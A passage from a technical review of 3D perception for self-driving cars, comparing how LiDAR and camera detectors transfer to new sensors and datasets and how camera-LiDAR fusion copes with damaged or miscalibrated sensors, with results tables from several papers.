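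Malić and colleagues expect LiDARs as sparse as the one used for nuScenes to become obsolete. Until then, GBlobs looks useful for moving a model between dense LiDARs or to a denser one, and LiDAR Distillation for moving a model to a sparser one. Combining the two methods may be difficult, because thinning Waymo's scans to match nuScenes would also leave GBlobs with many voxels that contain only one or two points.

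### Separating the sensor from the place

Researchers broadly agree that a LiDAR detector loses accuracy on an unfamiliar LiDAR, and that matching the density of the training scans to the new sensor recovers some of the loss. They disagree about how much of the accuracy drop between datasets comes from the sensor. The evidence on moving from sparse to dense LiDARs is also mixed, and results from UniFlow, a model trained on several datasets at once, suggest that density matters less.

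To separate the effect of the sensor from that of the place, engineers could put LiDARs A and B on the same car and record with both in two cities, P and Q. They would label each moment once for both sensors, train four detectors on equally many scans, one for each combination of sensor and city, and test all four on sensor B in city Q. The detector trained on B in Q is the native model. The one trained on A in Q differs only in its training sensor, so the amount by which it scores below the native model is the loss due to the sensor. The same comparison gives the loss due to the place for the detector trained on B in P, and the loss when both change for the one trained on A in P.

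Suppose these detectors score 60, 52, 45 and 30. Changing the sensor lowers the score by 8 points and changing the place lowers it by 15, but changing both lowers it by 30, which is 7 more than the two drops combined. A company with those results would gain more from recording data in the new city with its old LiDAR than in the old city with the new one.

Existing datasets come close to this design but don't complete it. *ParisLuco3D* (Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues, 2023) recorded central Paris with the same model of LiDAR as nuScenes, which changes the place but keeps the device. But its LiDAR stood 3.7 metres above the ground on a van and turned half as fast as the one in nuScenes, so it recorded points twice as close together along each beam. A clean test would have to keep mounting height and rotation speed fixed, or vary them separately. Bosch already has simultaneous recordings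 from two LiDARs in six countries, so it could run most of the experiment by training on some countries and testing on the others.

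## Does training on many sensors prepare a model for a new one?

Adapting a detector to a new LiDAR requires recordings from that LiDAR, which a company may not have when it chooses the sensor. The company could instead train on many sensors in advance and hope the model works with whichever one it uses next. Supporters expect that with enough varied training data, the choice of sensor will not matter. Sceptics point out that LiDAR detectors trained on several datasets have often scored lower than detectors trained on one, even when the training data included the test sensor.

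A model that works well on all of its training sensors is useful to a company whose cars carry different sensors, but only a test on a sensor left out of training can show whether the model is ready for a new one.

### Why merged datasets interfere

*Uni3D* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained the detector Voxel R-CNN on Waymo, on nuScenes and on both. The table gives its 3D AP on Waymo and its bird's-eye-view AP on nuScenes.

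| Training data | Waymo vehicles | nuScenes cars | nuScenes pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 75.1 | 34.1 | 3.0 |
| nuScenes | 36.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Both, merged | 66.7 | 51.4 | 15.0 |
| Both, with Uni3D | 75.3 | 60.2 | 30.1 |

Merging the datasets lowered the Waymo score by 8 points, although it gave the model more training data than Waymo alone. Training on one dataset and then the other did not help either. A model trained on nuScenes and then Waymo scored 34.3 on nuScenes cars, almost the same as a model trained only on Waymo.

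Some of the interference comes from the area a detector covers. Engineers usually set this area separately for each dataset, such as 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side for KITTI, and 75.2 metres in every direction for Waymo. A detector trained on both datasets with separate areas scored 26.9 on Waymo vehicles, while Uni3D, which uses one shared area, scored 74.8. The merged model in the table already used a shared area, so its 8-point loss has other causes.

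Most of that loss comes from the way networks rescale their features. Many layers subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation, both computed over the whole training mixture. Suppose one channel averages 10 on Waymo scans and 2 on nuScenes scans, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and a car raises it by 2 on both. An equal mixture of the two has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. After rescaling, the car has a value of 1.5 on Waymo and −0.5 on nuScenes, so the next layer receives different values for the same object.

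Uni3D keeps separate statistics for each dataset t:

rescaled x = (x − μ_t) / √(v_t + ξ)

μ_t is the channel's average on dataset t, v_t is its variance, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both cars in the example now have a value of 2. Moving the coordinate origin to the ground, to compensate for different mounting heights, raised the merged model's Waymo score from 66.7 to 69.4. Using separate statistics for each dataset then raised it to 75.2.

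Datasets also have conflicting label rules. Waymo puts cars and trucks in one vehicle class, while nuScenes separates them. Uni3D therefore uses a shared network with separate output layers for each dataset. When trained on Waymo, nuScenes and KITTI together, the Uni3D version of Voxel R-CNN beat the native model on each dataset, so its transfer loss was negative on every sensor it was trained on.

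Uni3D's separate statistics and output layers for each dataset make it awkward to use with an unfamiliar sensor. Each scan has to be matched to the dataset it resembles, and a new LiDAR has no statistics or output layers of its own, so an engineer must reuse those of an old one.

### From Waymo and nuScenes to KITTI

Zhang and colleagues also tested zero-shot transfer to KITTI, using the detector PV-RCNN. The table gives its AP for cars. The last two columns give results after the model trained further on unlabeled KITTI scans, using the self-training method ST3D and the average size of KITTI's cars.

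| Training data | Zero-shot, bird's-eye view | Zero-shot, 3D | With ST3D, bird's-eye view | With ST3D, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 61.2 | 22.0 | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| nuScenes | 68.2 | 37.2 | 84.3 | 72.9 |
| Both, with Uni3D | 73.5 | 39.7 | 88.3 | 77.0 |

Joint training raised the zero-shot score in bird's-eye view from 68.15 to 73.51. But in a different experiment, Zhang and colleagues report 74.37 for PV-RCNN trained only on nuScenes and tested on KITTI. Compared with that model, the jointly trained one scored slightly lower in bird's-eye view and about 3 points higher in 3D. The improvement from joint training may be no larger than the difference between two training runs.

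A native PV-RCNN scored 89.4 in bird's-eye view and 83.2 in 3D on KITTI, while the zero-shot Uni3D model scored 16 points lower in bird's-eye view and 43 lower in 3D. Many of its boxes were evidently in about the right place on the road but had the wrong height or vertical position. Using unlabelled KITTI scans and the size correction reduced the gaps to 1 and 6 points. A company would therefore gain far more from collecting a few days of driving scans with the new LiDAR than from buying a second labelled dataset.

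Pooling looks better when the company can label a few scans from the new sensor. With 5% of the nuScenes labels, roughly 1,400 scans, Voxel R-CNN scored 30.0 on nuScenes cars in bird's-eye view. Adding the KITTI dataset through Uni3D raised this to 51.8, close to the 53.6 it reached with all the nuScenes labels and no KITTI data. Some of the gain may come from longer training. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data, so a small dataset gives the network few updates. Training on 1% of the labels without KITTI gave a score of zero, which suggests the network had barely started to learn.

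### Predicting motion instead of objects

Pooling has worked better for scene flow, which means estimating how far each LiDAR point moves in 3D between consecutive scans. In *UniFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing network, Flow4D, on three datasets separately and tested each version on all three. Their main measure divides the error by the distance moved, so that slow road users count as much as fast ones. A 5-centimetre error counts as 0.33 for a pedestrian who moves 15 centimetres between scans, but as 0.025 for a car that moves 2 metres.

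| Trained on | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.463 |
| Waymo | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.408 |
| nuScenes | 0.357 | 0.364 | 0.230 |

On Argoverse 2, the model trained on Waymo was almost as good as the one trained on Argoverse 2 itself. It was slightly better on objects moving faster than 2 metres per scan (72 kilometres per hour), with an error of 0.098 compared with 0.103. Waymo has more fast objects than Argoverse 2, and its point clouds are denser. Li and colleagues concluded that density has little effect on transfer, and that a network needs to train on fast motion to predict it.

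The nuScenes results fit the claim about density less well. The Waymo model had an error of 0.408 on nuScenes, 77% higher than the native model's. Li and colleagues attribute the nuScenes model's poor transfer to its small training set, but that cannot explain why models trained on the larger datasets also do badly on nuScenes scans. The nuScenes LiDAR has half as many beams as Argoverse 2's pair of LiDARs, so sparse scans may still be a problem for scene flow.

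For UniFlow, Li and colleagues retrained three existing networks on all three datasets together, without changing their design. They converted every dataset to ten scans per second, since a different interval would change how far everything moves between scans. To imitate other sensors, they shifted the scan up or down by 0.5 to 2 metres in 80% of the training examples, as if the LiDAR were at a different height. They also deleted every second beam in 35% of the examples, except on nuScenes, which is already sparse.

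They then tested the networks on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded mostly on highways with two 64-beam LiDARs on a truck. The next table shows the results for ΔFlow, one of the three networks. The last column is the average error in centimetres on points that belong to moving objects.

| Training data for ΔFlow | Error relative to motion | Error on moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| TruckScenes (native) | 0.402 | 16.3 cm |
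| Waymo | 0.357 | 117.8 cm |
| Waymo, nuScenes, Argoverse 2 | 0.331 | 84.2 cm |
| The same, with imitated sensors (UniFlow) | 0.283 | 45.8 cm |

UniFlow had a lower relative error than the native model, so its transfer loss on that measure is negative. But its error on moving objects was 45.8 centimetres, almost three times the native model's. At ten scans per second, that is a speed error of 4.6 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for the native model. Li and colleagues regard the centimetre measure as biased, and it does tend to hide errors on pedestrians, for whom UniFlow was clearly better. Highway trucking, however, mainly requires accurate speed estimates for fast vehicles, and UniFlow's training data contained little fast motion.

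The native model is also a weak baseline. ΔFlow trained on Waymo alone had a lower relative error, probably because TruckScenes has only about 20,000 labelled training scans and highways have few pedestrians.

Imitating other sensors reduced the relative error by 0.048, and adding the two extra datasets reduced it by 0.026. A company may therefore get much of the benefit of variety from its own recordings. But training can prepare a network only for properties that vary in the data. All the training scans were a tenth of a second apart, and when Li and colleagues tested UniFlow on nuScenes scans half a second apart, ΔFlow's error rose from 0.140 to 0.398.

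### Why motion may transfer more easily than detection

Scene flow has the same definition in every dataset, but the definitions of object classes vary. For example, a bicycle label includes the rider in Waymo but not in nuScenes, so a detector trained on both learns from contradictory labels. A detector also relies on typical car sizes, which differ between countries. A flow network only has to compare two scans from the same LiDAR, and an unusual pattern of points will usually appear in both.

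To test the importance of labels, Li and colleagues gave a larger version of Flow4D a second output that classified each point as a car, another vehicle, a pedestrian, or a cyclist or similar. On TruckScenes, the network trained on the other three datasets had a lower relative flow error than the native network (0.288 against 0.462), but it was worse at classifying points, with an mIoU of 40.5 against 64.6. Both outputs used the same internal features and training scans, which is good evidence that transfer depends on the task as well as the sensor.

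The pooled network did not do worse at classification on the sensors in its training. Its mIoU on Waymo was lower, 64.0 against 79.1 for the native Waymo model, only because its average included the "other" class, for which the native model has no score. Over the remaining three classes, the pooled network averaged 85.3. Joint training therefore improved classification on familiar LiDARs but did not prepare the network to classify points from a truck's LiDAR.

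### One encoder for streets, rooms and toys

The strongest version of the argument for scale is that one network should be trained on all point clouds. *Utonia* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pretrained an encoder, the part of a network that computes features, without labels on about 250,000 point clouds from street LiDARs, indoor scans, aerial surveys and video, and on a million computer models of objects.

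The main obstacle was scale. The network groups points into cells, and a cell size that suits a street is too coarse for a cup. The researchers first trained a small version in which every source kept its usual cell size. With the encoder frozen and one simple layer trained on Waymo's labels, this version reached an mIoU of 43.9 on Waymo, compared with 60.5 for an encoder pretrained on Waymo alone.

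Utonia fixes the cell size and rescales the coordinates instead. A toy car 9 centimetres long, enlarged 50 times, covers as many cells as a real car of 4.5 metres. Rescaling raised the score on Waymo to 56.6. Adding a continuous encoding of the points' relative positions raised it to 59.2, but it also raised the score of the encoder trained only on Waymo to 62.1. Pooling still lowered the small network's score by about 3 points.

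The full Utonia encoder, which is more than three times as large and trained on all the data, scored 63.8. Concerto, an earlier encoder that Zhang and colleagues retrained on outdoor data only, scored 62.2. The gain from pooling is 1.6 points, which is small for so much extra data.

Utonia's input includes the colour and surface direction of each point. The researchers copied the colours from the cameras and made points outside every image black. During pretraining they randomly blanked the colours or surface directions of whole scans and of single points, as in modality dropout. Removing colour from nuScenes lowered the frozen encoder's score only from 75.5 to 74.5. Concerto was not trained this way, and its score fell from 74.2 to 42.7.

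The next table gives Utonia's mIoU on three street datasets. SemanticKITTI consists of KITTI scans with a class for every point.

| Model | nuScenes | Waymo | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utonia, frozen, with one trained layer | 75.5 | 63.8 | 67.7 |
| Utonia, all parameters trained further | 82.2 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Similar network trained from scratch | 80.4 | 71.3 | 70.8 |

None of these scores is zero-shot, because even the frozen encoder needs a final layer trained on labels from the test dataset. All three datasets were also in Utonia's pretraining data. The results show that one encoder can work with many sensors from its pretraining data, but no test used a LiDAR that was absent from that data.

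*Vernata*, by Lemke, Liniger and colleagues (2026), provides a rough test of that kind. They froze Sonata, an encoder pretrained only on indoor scans, and trained one layer on top of it with Waymo's labels. It scored 43.7, compared with 68.3 for a network trained from scratch on the same labels. Continuing the pretraining on unlabelled Waymo scans raised the frozen encoder's score to 49.8, and the Vernata method, which adds thinned scans and an image teacher, raised it to 57.1. The indoor encoder clearly transferred poorly to street LiDAR, but the 24.6-point gap to the network trained from scratch is not purely a transfer loss, because that network also had a much larger output stage.

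Lemke and colleagues also trained versions on reduced inputs, without the image teacher. On Waymo, a version with coordinates, colour and surface directions scored 51.8, one without surface directions scored 51.2, and one with only coordinates scored 50.2. A company could therefore leave colour out from the start, lose less than two points, and no longer depend on the cameras. Each version trained on the inputs it would later receive, so the test does not show what happens when colour disappears after training.

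### Changing the lens or the camera's height

Camera networks have their own version of the device problem, because the size of an object in the image depends on the lens. An object H metres high at a distance of z metres covers h pixels, where

h = f·H/z

A car 1.5 metres high and 30 metres away is 50 pixels high in an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 75 pixels high with a focal length of 1,500 pixels. A network trained only on the first camera has learned that a car 75 pixels high is 20 metres away (1,000 × 1.5/75), so it places the car 10 metres too close in the second camera's image.

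Changing the camera's mounting height has a similar effect, because a network can also estimate distance from where a car's wheels touch the road. With the first lens 1.5 metres above a flat road, the same car's wheels touch the road 50 pixels below the horizon. Raising the camera to 2 metres moves that point to 67 pixels below, and a network trained at the lower height would estimate the distance as 22.5 metres.

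Engineers can remove the effect of the lens by training the network to predict distances for a virtual camera with a fixed focal length f_v, and then converting them:

z = z_v × f/f_v

If f_v is 1,000 pixels, the network's estimate of 20 metres for the longer lens becomes 20 × 1.5 = 30 metres. Camera height is harder to correct, because raising a camera shifts near objects in the image more than distant ones. A program needs to know how far away everything is to redraw the image as a lower camera would have recorded it. UniDrive, a method for cars with several cameras, redraws each car's images as views from a common set of virtual cameras and fills in the missing distances by making assumptions about the ground. These assumptions are reasonable for the road surface but not for a pedestrian standing on it.

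Training on many cameras together can be difficult even when their geometry is known. In *Towards Unified 3D Object Detection via Algorithm and Data Unification*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined indoor and outdoor images, with objects ranging from a few metres to more than 100 metres away, and found that existing bird's-eye-view detectors trained poorly on the mixture. Label rules conflicted here too, since one dataset labels pictures on walls and another ignores them.

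The UniMODE detector includes a small branch that estimates which type of training data an image resembles, and the network adjusts its features accordingly. Unlike Uni3D, it does not need an engineer to name the dataset, but it can only match an unfamiliar camera to the types it was trained on. Li, Xu and colleagues report that training on more types of data generally improved detection on unfamiliar types.

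### Moving the LiDAR to another part of the car

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie et al., 2026) describes a 2025 competition with a track that tested whether LiDAR detectors cope with new sensor placements. Teams trained detectors on simulated scans and ran them on scans from other placements without retraining. The organisers' baseline, the LiDAR part of a BEVFusion detector, had an mAP of 60.5, and the winning entry reached 78.4.

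The winning team used GBlobs' local shape descriptions for points within 30 metres and ordinary coordinates for the sparser points farther away. The team also combined predictions from ten altered copies of each scan, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gain came from the shape descriptions.

Another team measured the value of variety more directly. Combining several consecutive scans, which makes the point cloud denser, raised its model's mAP from 60.5 to 72.9. Then adding training data from several LiDAR placements raised it only to 74.3. The mixed placements might have helped more if the team had added them first, but most of the improvement evidently came from the denser point clouds.

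A team that used both methods scored 90.4 with fixed placements and 74.6 with variable ones, so a difference of about 16 points remained after mixed training. Part of it may be a sensor gap, since some placements may give a worse view of the street. Kong and colleagues report no native models for the test placements, so the size of that part is unknown.

A separate track required one detector that works on cars, drones and four-legged robots, with labels only from cars. The winner pretrained on six driving datasets with different LiDARs. It also fitted a plane to the ground in each scan and rotated the scan until the plane was level. The rotation added 5.1 points, and further training on the competition's own data added 3.0. The team did not compare pretraining on six datasets with pretraining on one, so the result does not show how much the variety of datasets contributed.

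### Do images help on an unfamiliar dataset?

A car with both a camera and LiDAR might cope better with a new LiDAR, because its camera images stay much the same. Hegde, Lohit and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* by training Voxel R-CNN on one dataset, with and without images, and testing it on another with no adaptation. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an overlap threshold of 0.7. Lyft is another driving dataset.

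| Training → test | LiDAR | LiDAR and images | Native, LiDAR | Native, LiDAR and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 15.0 | 6.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 2.9 | 8.9 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| Waymo → Lyft | 42.0 | 42.3 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| nuScenes → Lyft | 13.8 | 23.7 | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 14.5 | 18.6 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| Lyft → Waymo | 45.2 | 54.9 | 74.6 | 74.7 |

Adding images helped most when a model trained on Lyft was tested on Waymo. It raised that model's score by 9.7 points but raised the score of a model trained on Waymo by only 0.1, which narrowed the gap between them from 29 points to 20. When a model trained on Waymo was tested on KITTI, adding images lowered the score for cars from 15.0 to 6.0. Across eight pairs of datasets and three classes, images raised the score in 19 of 24 cases, including all eight for cyclists but only four of eight for pedestrians.

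Two pairs tested on nuScenes are missing from the table because the native LiDAR model is too weak to compare against. It scored only 18.4 on nuScenes cars, while a model trained on KITTI scored 20.7.

Hegde and colleagues then trained on two datasets at once, adding an objective that makes car features similar across datasets and different from those of pedestrians and cyclists. An image-based model trained on KITTI and Lyft scored 46.6 on Waymo cars, 8 points below the model trained on Lyft alone. Hegde and colleagues suspect this is because the average Lyft car is closer in size to Waymo's than the average KITTI car is. Adding a dataset can therefore make a model worse on a new sensor if the added data resembles the new sensor's data less than the original training data does. Engineers cannot check this until they have the new sensor.

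### Holding out a sensor type

No experiment so far has had both an unfamiliar type of sensor and a good native model to compare with. KITTI was new to the Uni3D detector and has a strong native model, but its LiDAR is a spinning 64-beam unit, much like Waymo's. Li and colleagues tested an unfamiliar type with AEVAScenes, a dataset recorded with six LiDARs that send out a continuous laser signal instead of pulses. Training ΔFlow on three datasets reduced its relative error there to 0.303, from 0.391 for the best model trained on a single dataset. The team did not train a native model because AEVAScenes has only 65 recorded scenes, so it is unknown how much of the 0.303 is transfer loss.

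A better test would hold out one sensor type, such as these continuous-signal LiDARs, from the training and pretraining of the detectors being tested for transfer. Engineers would record and label enough scans from it to train a good native detector, and set some aside for testing. They would train the other detectors on one, two, four and eight other sensors and run each on the held-out sensor. Every detector should train on the same total number of scans, so that the benefit of more data isn't mistaken for a benefit of more variety.

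If training on many sensors prepares a model for a new one, the performance it loses on the new sensor should keep shrinking towards zero as the number of training sensors grows. If the loss levels off at, say, 10 points after the fourth sensor, a company would do better to spend its money labelling scans from each new LiDAR than collecting more scans from older sensors.

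## Does training for a missing sensor help when a sensor is damaged?

The data from a car's sensors can stop resembling the network's training data even if no sensor is replaced. Fog can thin the point cloud, dirt can cover part of a lens, or a minor collision can turn a camera by a degree or two. Modality dropout trains detectors such as UniBEV and CMT to work without one sensor, so an engineer might expect it to help with a faulty one too.

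If a sensor sends nothing, a program can detect the gap and run the network on the remaining data. A damaged sensor keeps sending data in the right format, so nothing triggers that switch. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) call such sensors "corrupted-but-present".

UniBEV adjusts its weights when a sensor is missing but not when one is damaged. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.73 for LiDAR and 0.27 for the camera, losing the LiDAR lowered the merged feature only from 1.73 to 1, because the camera's weight rose to 1. If fog instead weakens the LiDAR feature from 2 to 0.2, the weights stay the same and the merged feature falls to 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 1 = 0.42, which is weaker evidence of a car than the camera alone would have given.

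### Simulating damage

nuScenes contains too little severe fog, rain or lens dirt for controlled tests, as Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, point out. Researchers therefore damage clean recordings. The table lists some common methods.

| Damage | How researchers simulate it |
|---|---|
| Lost beams | Keep only every second, fourth or eighth LiDAR beam |
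| Narrowed field of view | Keep only the LiDAR points in the front 180 or 120 degrees |
| Missing returns | Delete all the LiDAR points on randomly chosen objects |
| Dirty lens | Blur parts of the image, using the shapes of real dirt patches |
| Darkness | Darken every pixel and add noise |
| Shifted calibration | Rotate and shift one sensor's data relative to the other's |
| Delay | Combine camera and LiDAR data from different moments |

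Deleting beams or points leaves the remaining data correct, whereas calibration errors and delays put data in the wrong place. A rotation error of 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by 1.7 metres. If the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts stationary objects by 1.4 metres.

Fog and snow affect both sensors, so a test suite in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies fog, snow and motion blur to the images and the point cloud together, at the same severity.

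*MultiCorrupt* (2024) is a benchmark with ten kinds of damage, including weather, misalignment and delay. It has three levels of severity and scores detectors by their resistance ability, which is the score on damaged data divided by the score on clean data. Averaged over N kinds of damage c and the three severities s, it is

mean resistance ability = (1/3N) × Σ NDS(c,s) / NDS(clean)

Liu's BEVFusion has an NDS of 70.3 on clean data, which falls to 63.4, 48.2 and 30.5 as the LiDAR loses more beams. The ratios to the clean score are 0.90, 0.69 and 0.43, and their average, 0.67, is the model's resistance ability for lost beams.

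Resistance ability compares each detector's score on damaged data with its own score on clean data, so a low clean score makes a detector look more robust. Across five kinds of damage, UniBEV has a mean resistance ability of 0.766 and BEVFusion 0.749. But BEVFusion's average NDS on the damaged data is slightly higher, at 52.7 compared with 52.5. UniBEV ranks first only because its clean NDS is 68.5, while BEVFusion's is 70.3.

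### Is a damaged sensor better than none?

Early evidence favoured fusion. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave their detector a camera branch that builds its bird's-eye-view grid without LiDAR points. They narrowed the LiDAR's field of view and compared the detector with TransFusion and its LiDAR-only version. The table gives mAP on nuScenes.

| LiDAR view | LiDAR only | TransFusion | BEVFusion (Liang) |
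|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 64.9 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| 180° | 27.8 | 31.1 | 46.4 |
| 120° | 19.0 | 21.0 | 41.5 |

BEVFusion's camera branch scores 22.7 on its own. With LiDAR covering only the front half of the view, BEVFusion would score about (67.9 + 22.7)/2 = 45.3 if it performed as well as usual in front of the car and only as well as its camera branch behind the car. It actually scored 46.4, which suggests that it used the cameras about as well as it could where LiDAR points were missing.

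However, Liang and colleagues had trained all three detectors further on scans with the same narrowed view. In their other test, with missing returns, such training raised BEVFusion's score from 40.8 to 50.3 but left the LiDAR-only model's at 34.6. TransFusion's score fell slightly, from 38.1 to 37.2, perhaps because the training penalised it for failing to detect objects that had no LiDAR points.

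Kumar and colleagues tested Liu's BEVFusion without training it on any damage. Blurring parts of the images lowered its mAP from 68.5 to 65.7, still slightly above the 64.7 of the LiDAR-only version. Deleting 90% of the LiDAR points instead lowered mAP to 50.1, far above the camera-only version's 35.6. In both tests, using the damaged sensor gave better results than leaving it out.

Research on panoptic segmentation, in which a network gives every LiDAR point a class and separates individual objects, such as two parked cars, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, a summary of his research, Mohan (2026) reports that fusing data from a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one uncorrupted sensor alone. Sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the panoptic quality (PQ) of leading fusion methods by 5 to 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

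Results from Mohan's own method, *UP-Fuse* (2026), show how large those drops are. On nuScenes, it scores 80.7 with both sensors and 74.9 with LiDAR alone, so the camera adds 5.8 points. A similar fusion method that dropped 5 points would be about level with LiDAR alone, and one that dropped 16 would be about 10 points behind. UP-Fuse estimates how uncertain the image features are and gives unreliable ones less weight. It lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong competing method.

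The disagreement probably comes from differences in the kind of damage. Kumar and colleagues deleted LiDAR points at random, so every remaining point was still correct. Calibration drift puts image features on the wrong objects, and nothing causes the network to ignore them.

### When darkness is worse than a blank image

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on several kinds of severe damage. In one test, all six camera images were blank. In another, the images were noisy and so dark that a pixel at half brightness dropped to about 2%. The next table gives mAP on nuScenes. MoME is a detector that sends each candidate object to a decoder specialised in camera data, LiDAR data or both.

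| Detector | Clean | Blank images | Darkness | Rain on the lens | Few LiDAR beams | 2° miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 69.2 | 62.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 12.1 | 46.8 |
| UniBEV | 65.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 25.6 | 48.0 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 32.6 | 50.1 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 50.7 | 23.1 | 52.6 |

All four detectors did worse with dark images than with no images. MoME lost 19 more points in the dark, and CMT, which trained with modality dropout, lost almost 7 more. Both could largely do without the cameras, but they evidently kept using them when the images were too dark to be useful. But another detector, DeepInteraction, did better with dark images than with blank ones, scoring 58.8 and 53.7 respectively.

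These results also show that an object detector using both sensors can do worse than one using only the undamaged sensor. BEVFusion scored 58.8 in the dark, about 6 points less than the LiDAR-only version in the test by Kumar and colleagues. With few LiDAR beams, it scored 12.1, compared with 35.6 for the camera-only version.

UniBEV and CMT, the two detectors trained with dropout, kept much more of their accuracy than BEVFusion when the LiDAR lost most of its beams. They had no such advantage in the dark or with rain on the lens. Dropout seems to help when damage removes most of a sensor's data, which resembles a missing sensor, but to help little when the data is present but misleading. The detectors also differ in design, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of dropout.

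### Testing missing-sensor training directly

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *SB-BEVFUSION*. They modified Liu's BEVFusion to average the camera and LiDAR grids instead of joining their channels, so the detector doesn't need zeros in place of a missing sensor's data. They froze the parts that process each sensor and trained the rest. As in MEFormer, they trained on camera alone, LiDAR alone and both together for every example. They used no damaged data in training, then tested the detector on five kinds of damage from MultiCorrupt.

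The table gives the NDS of both detectors. The last row is the average over all five kinds of damage and three severities.

| Test data | BEVFusion (Liu) | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, clean | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| LiDAR only | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Cameras only | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Both sensors, damaged | 52.7 | 53.2 |

Training for missing sensors raised the scores by 16 and 14 points when a sensor was missing, but by only half a point when a sensor was damaged. The mean resistance ability rose from 0.749 to a reported 0.768 for SB-BEVFusion, just ahead of UniBEV's 0.766, but dividing the published scores gives 0.763, which would put SB-BEVFusion slightly behind.

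A larger gain might have required training the frozen layers as well, since they process the damaged data first. Switching from joining to averaging may also account for some of the half-point gain. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that training a network to work without a sensor doesn't teach it to recognise when to ignore one.

MambaFusion, which was also trained with modality dropout, fits the same pattern. Narayanan and colleagues report that on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with corrupted data, it kept at least 99% of its score when the LiDAR lost part of its data. Its lead over a rival, RoboFusion, shrank from 5 points on clean data to an average of 0.5 in bad weather, and it was 1.9 points behind in snow. Snow affects both sensors, and dropout can't prepare a detector for that because it always leaves one sensor intact.

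### Repairing the features

Modules that attach to a finished detector, like ModalPatch, can also correct damaged features. The Post Fusion Stabilizer, by Dong and colleagues, sits between the merged grid and the layers that output the boxes. It works in three steps:

1. It rescales the channels of the whole grid, to correct changes such as a general loss of brightness.
2. It estimates how reliable each cell is, and reduces the features of unreliable cells.
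3. Two small networks predict what is missing, and the module adds their correction mainly where reliability is low.

For the second step, the training program compares each damaged scan with the original. If 5 of a cell's 20 LiDAR points remain, the module learns to rate the cell at 5/20 = 0.25. The module changes almost nothing at the start of training, so adding it doesn't disrupt a working detector.

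Adding the module to BEVFusion raised its mAP from 58.8 to 63.2 in the dark and from 12.1 to 17.5 with few LiDAR beams. With a miscalibrated LiDAR, the score rose only from 46.8 to 47.5. This may be partly because counting points can't reveal that they are in the wrong place. UniBEV gained more in that test, rising from 48.0 to 52.9. The module increased BEVFusion's running time by 8% and barely changed its score on clean data.

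The detector with the module still scored slightly lower in the dark than BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version (63.2 against 64.7). A program that detected darkness and switched to a LiDAR-only model would have done at least as well.

Dong and colleagues trained the module on the same eight kinds of damage that they tested, so these gains don't show how it handles an unfamiliar fault. Two other tests provide some evidence about that. On the weather simulations of nuScenes-C, the module raised BEVFusion's mAP from 54.1 to 67.9 in fog and from 62.8 to 65.5 in snow. Without further training, it also raised mAP on 200 real frames from the researchers' own car, which had one camera and a 32-beam LiDAR, from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. Night driving is a real change of conditions but not a sensor fault, and 200 frames is a small sample.

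Thai and colleagues instead repair each sensor's features before the detector merges them. They tested their camera repair on KITTI-C, which has 20 kinds of damage at five severities, and measured what percentage of its clean score each detector lost. Most of this loss remained after the repair, which reduced it from 14.1% to 11.9% for MVX-Net and from 14.3% to 11.0% for another detector, Focals Conv-F.

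### Choosing a sensor for each object

A detector can also estimate how reliable each sensor is and adjust its use of them. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes ReliFusion, which multiplies each sensor's contribution by a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network learns these scores by training on matching and corrupted pairs of LiDAR and camera data. With a 180-degree LiDAR view, ReliFusion had an mAP of 52.4, compared with 46.4 for Liang's BEVFusion. With no LiDAR points, the mAPs were 24.6 and 12.4.

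The confidence scores account for only a small part of ReliFusion's robustness. With the 180-degree view, a version without its special modules scored 33.3. Combining the six camera views and several consecutive frames raised this to 43.9, a new way of merging the two sensors raised it to 49.4, and the confidence scores added the last 3 points. Sadeghian and colleagues don't specify which kinds of corruption they used in training, so it is unclear whether the network had already trained on the kinds used in the tests.

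One confidence score per sensor is too coarse if dirt covers only one corner of a lens. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a network with separate camera, LiDAR and fused branches. The network chooses one branch for each candidate object, based on the features around the object and a summary of the whole scene. It learned to produce this summary by matching scenes to written descriptions of their conditions. Training also simulates a degraded or missing sensor and teaches the network to choose the branch that avoids that sensor.

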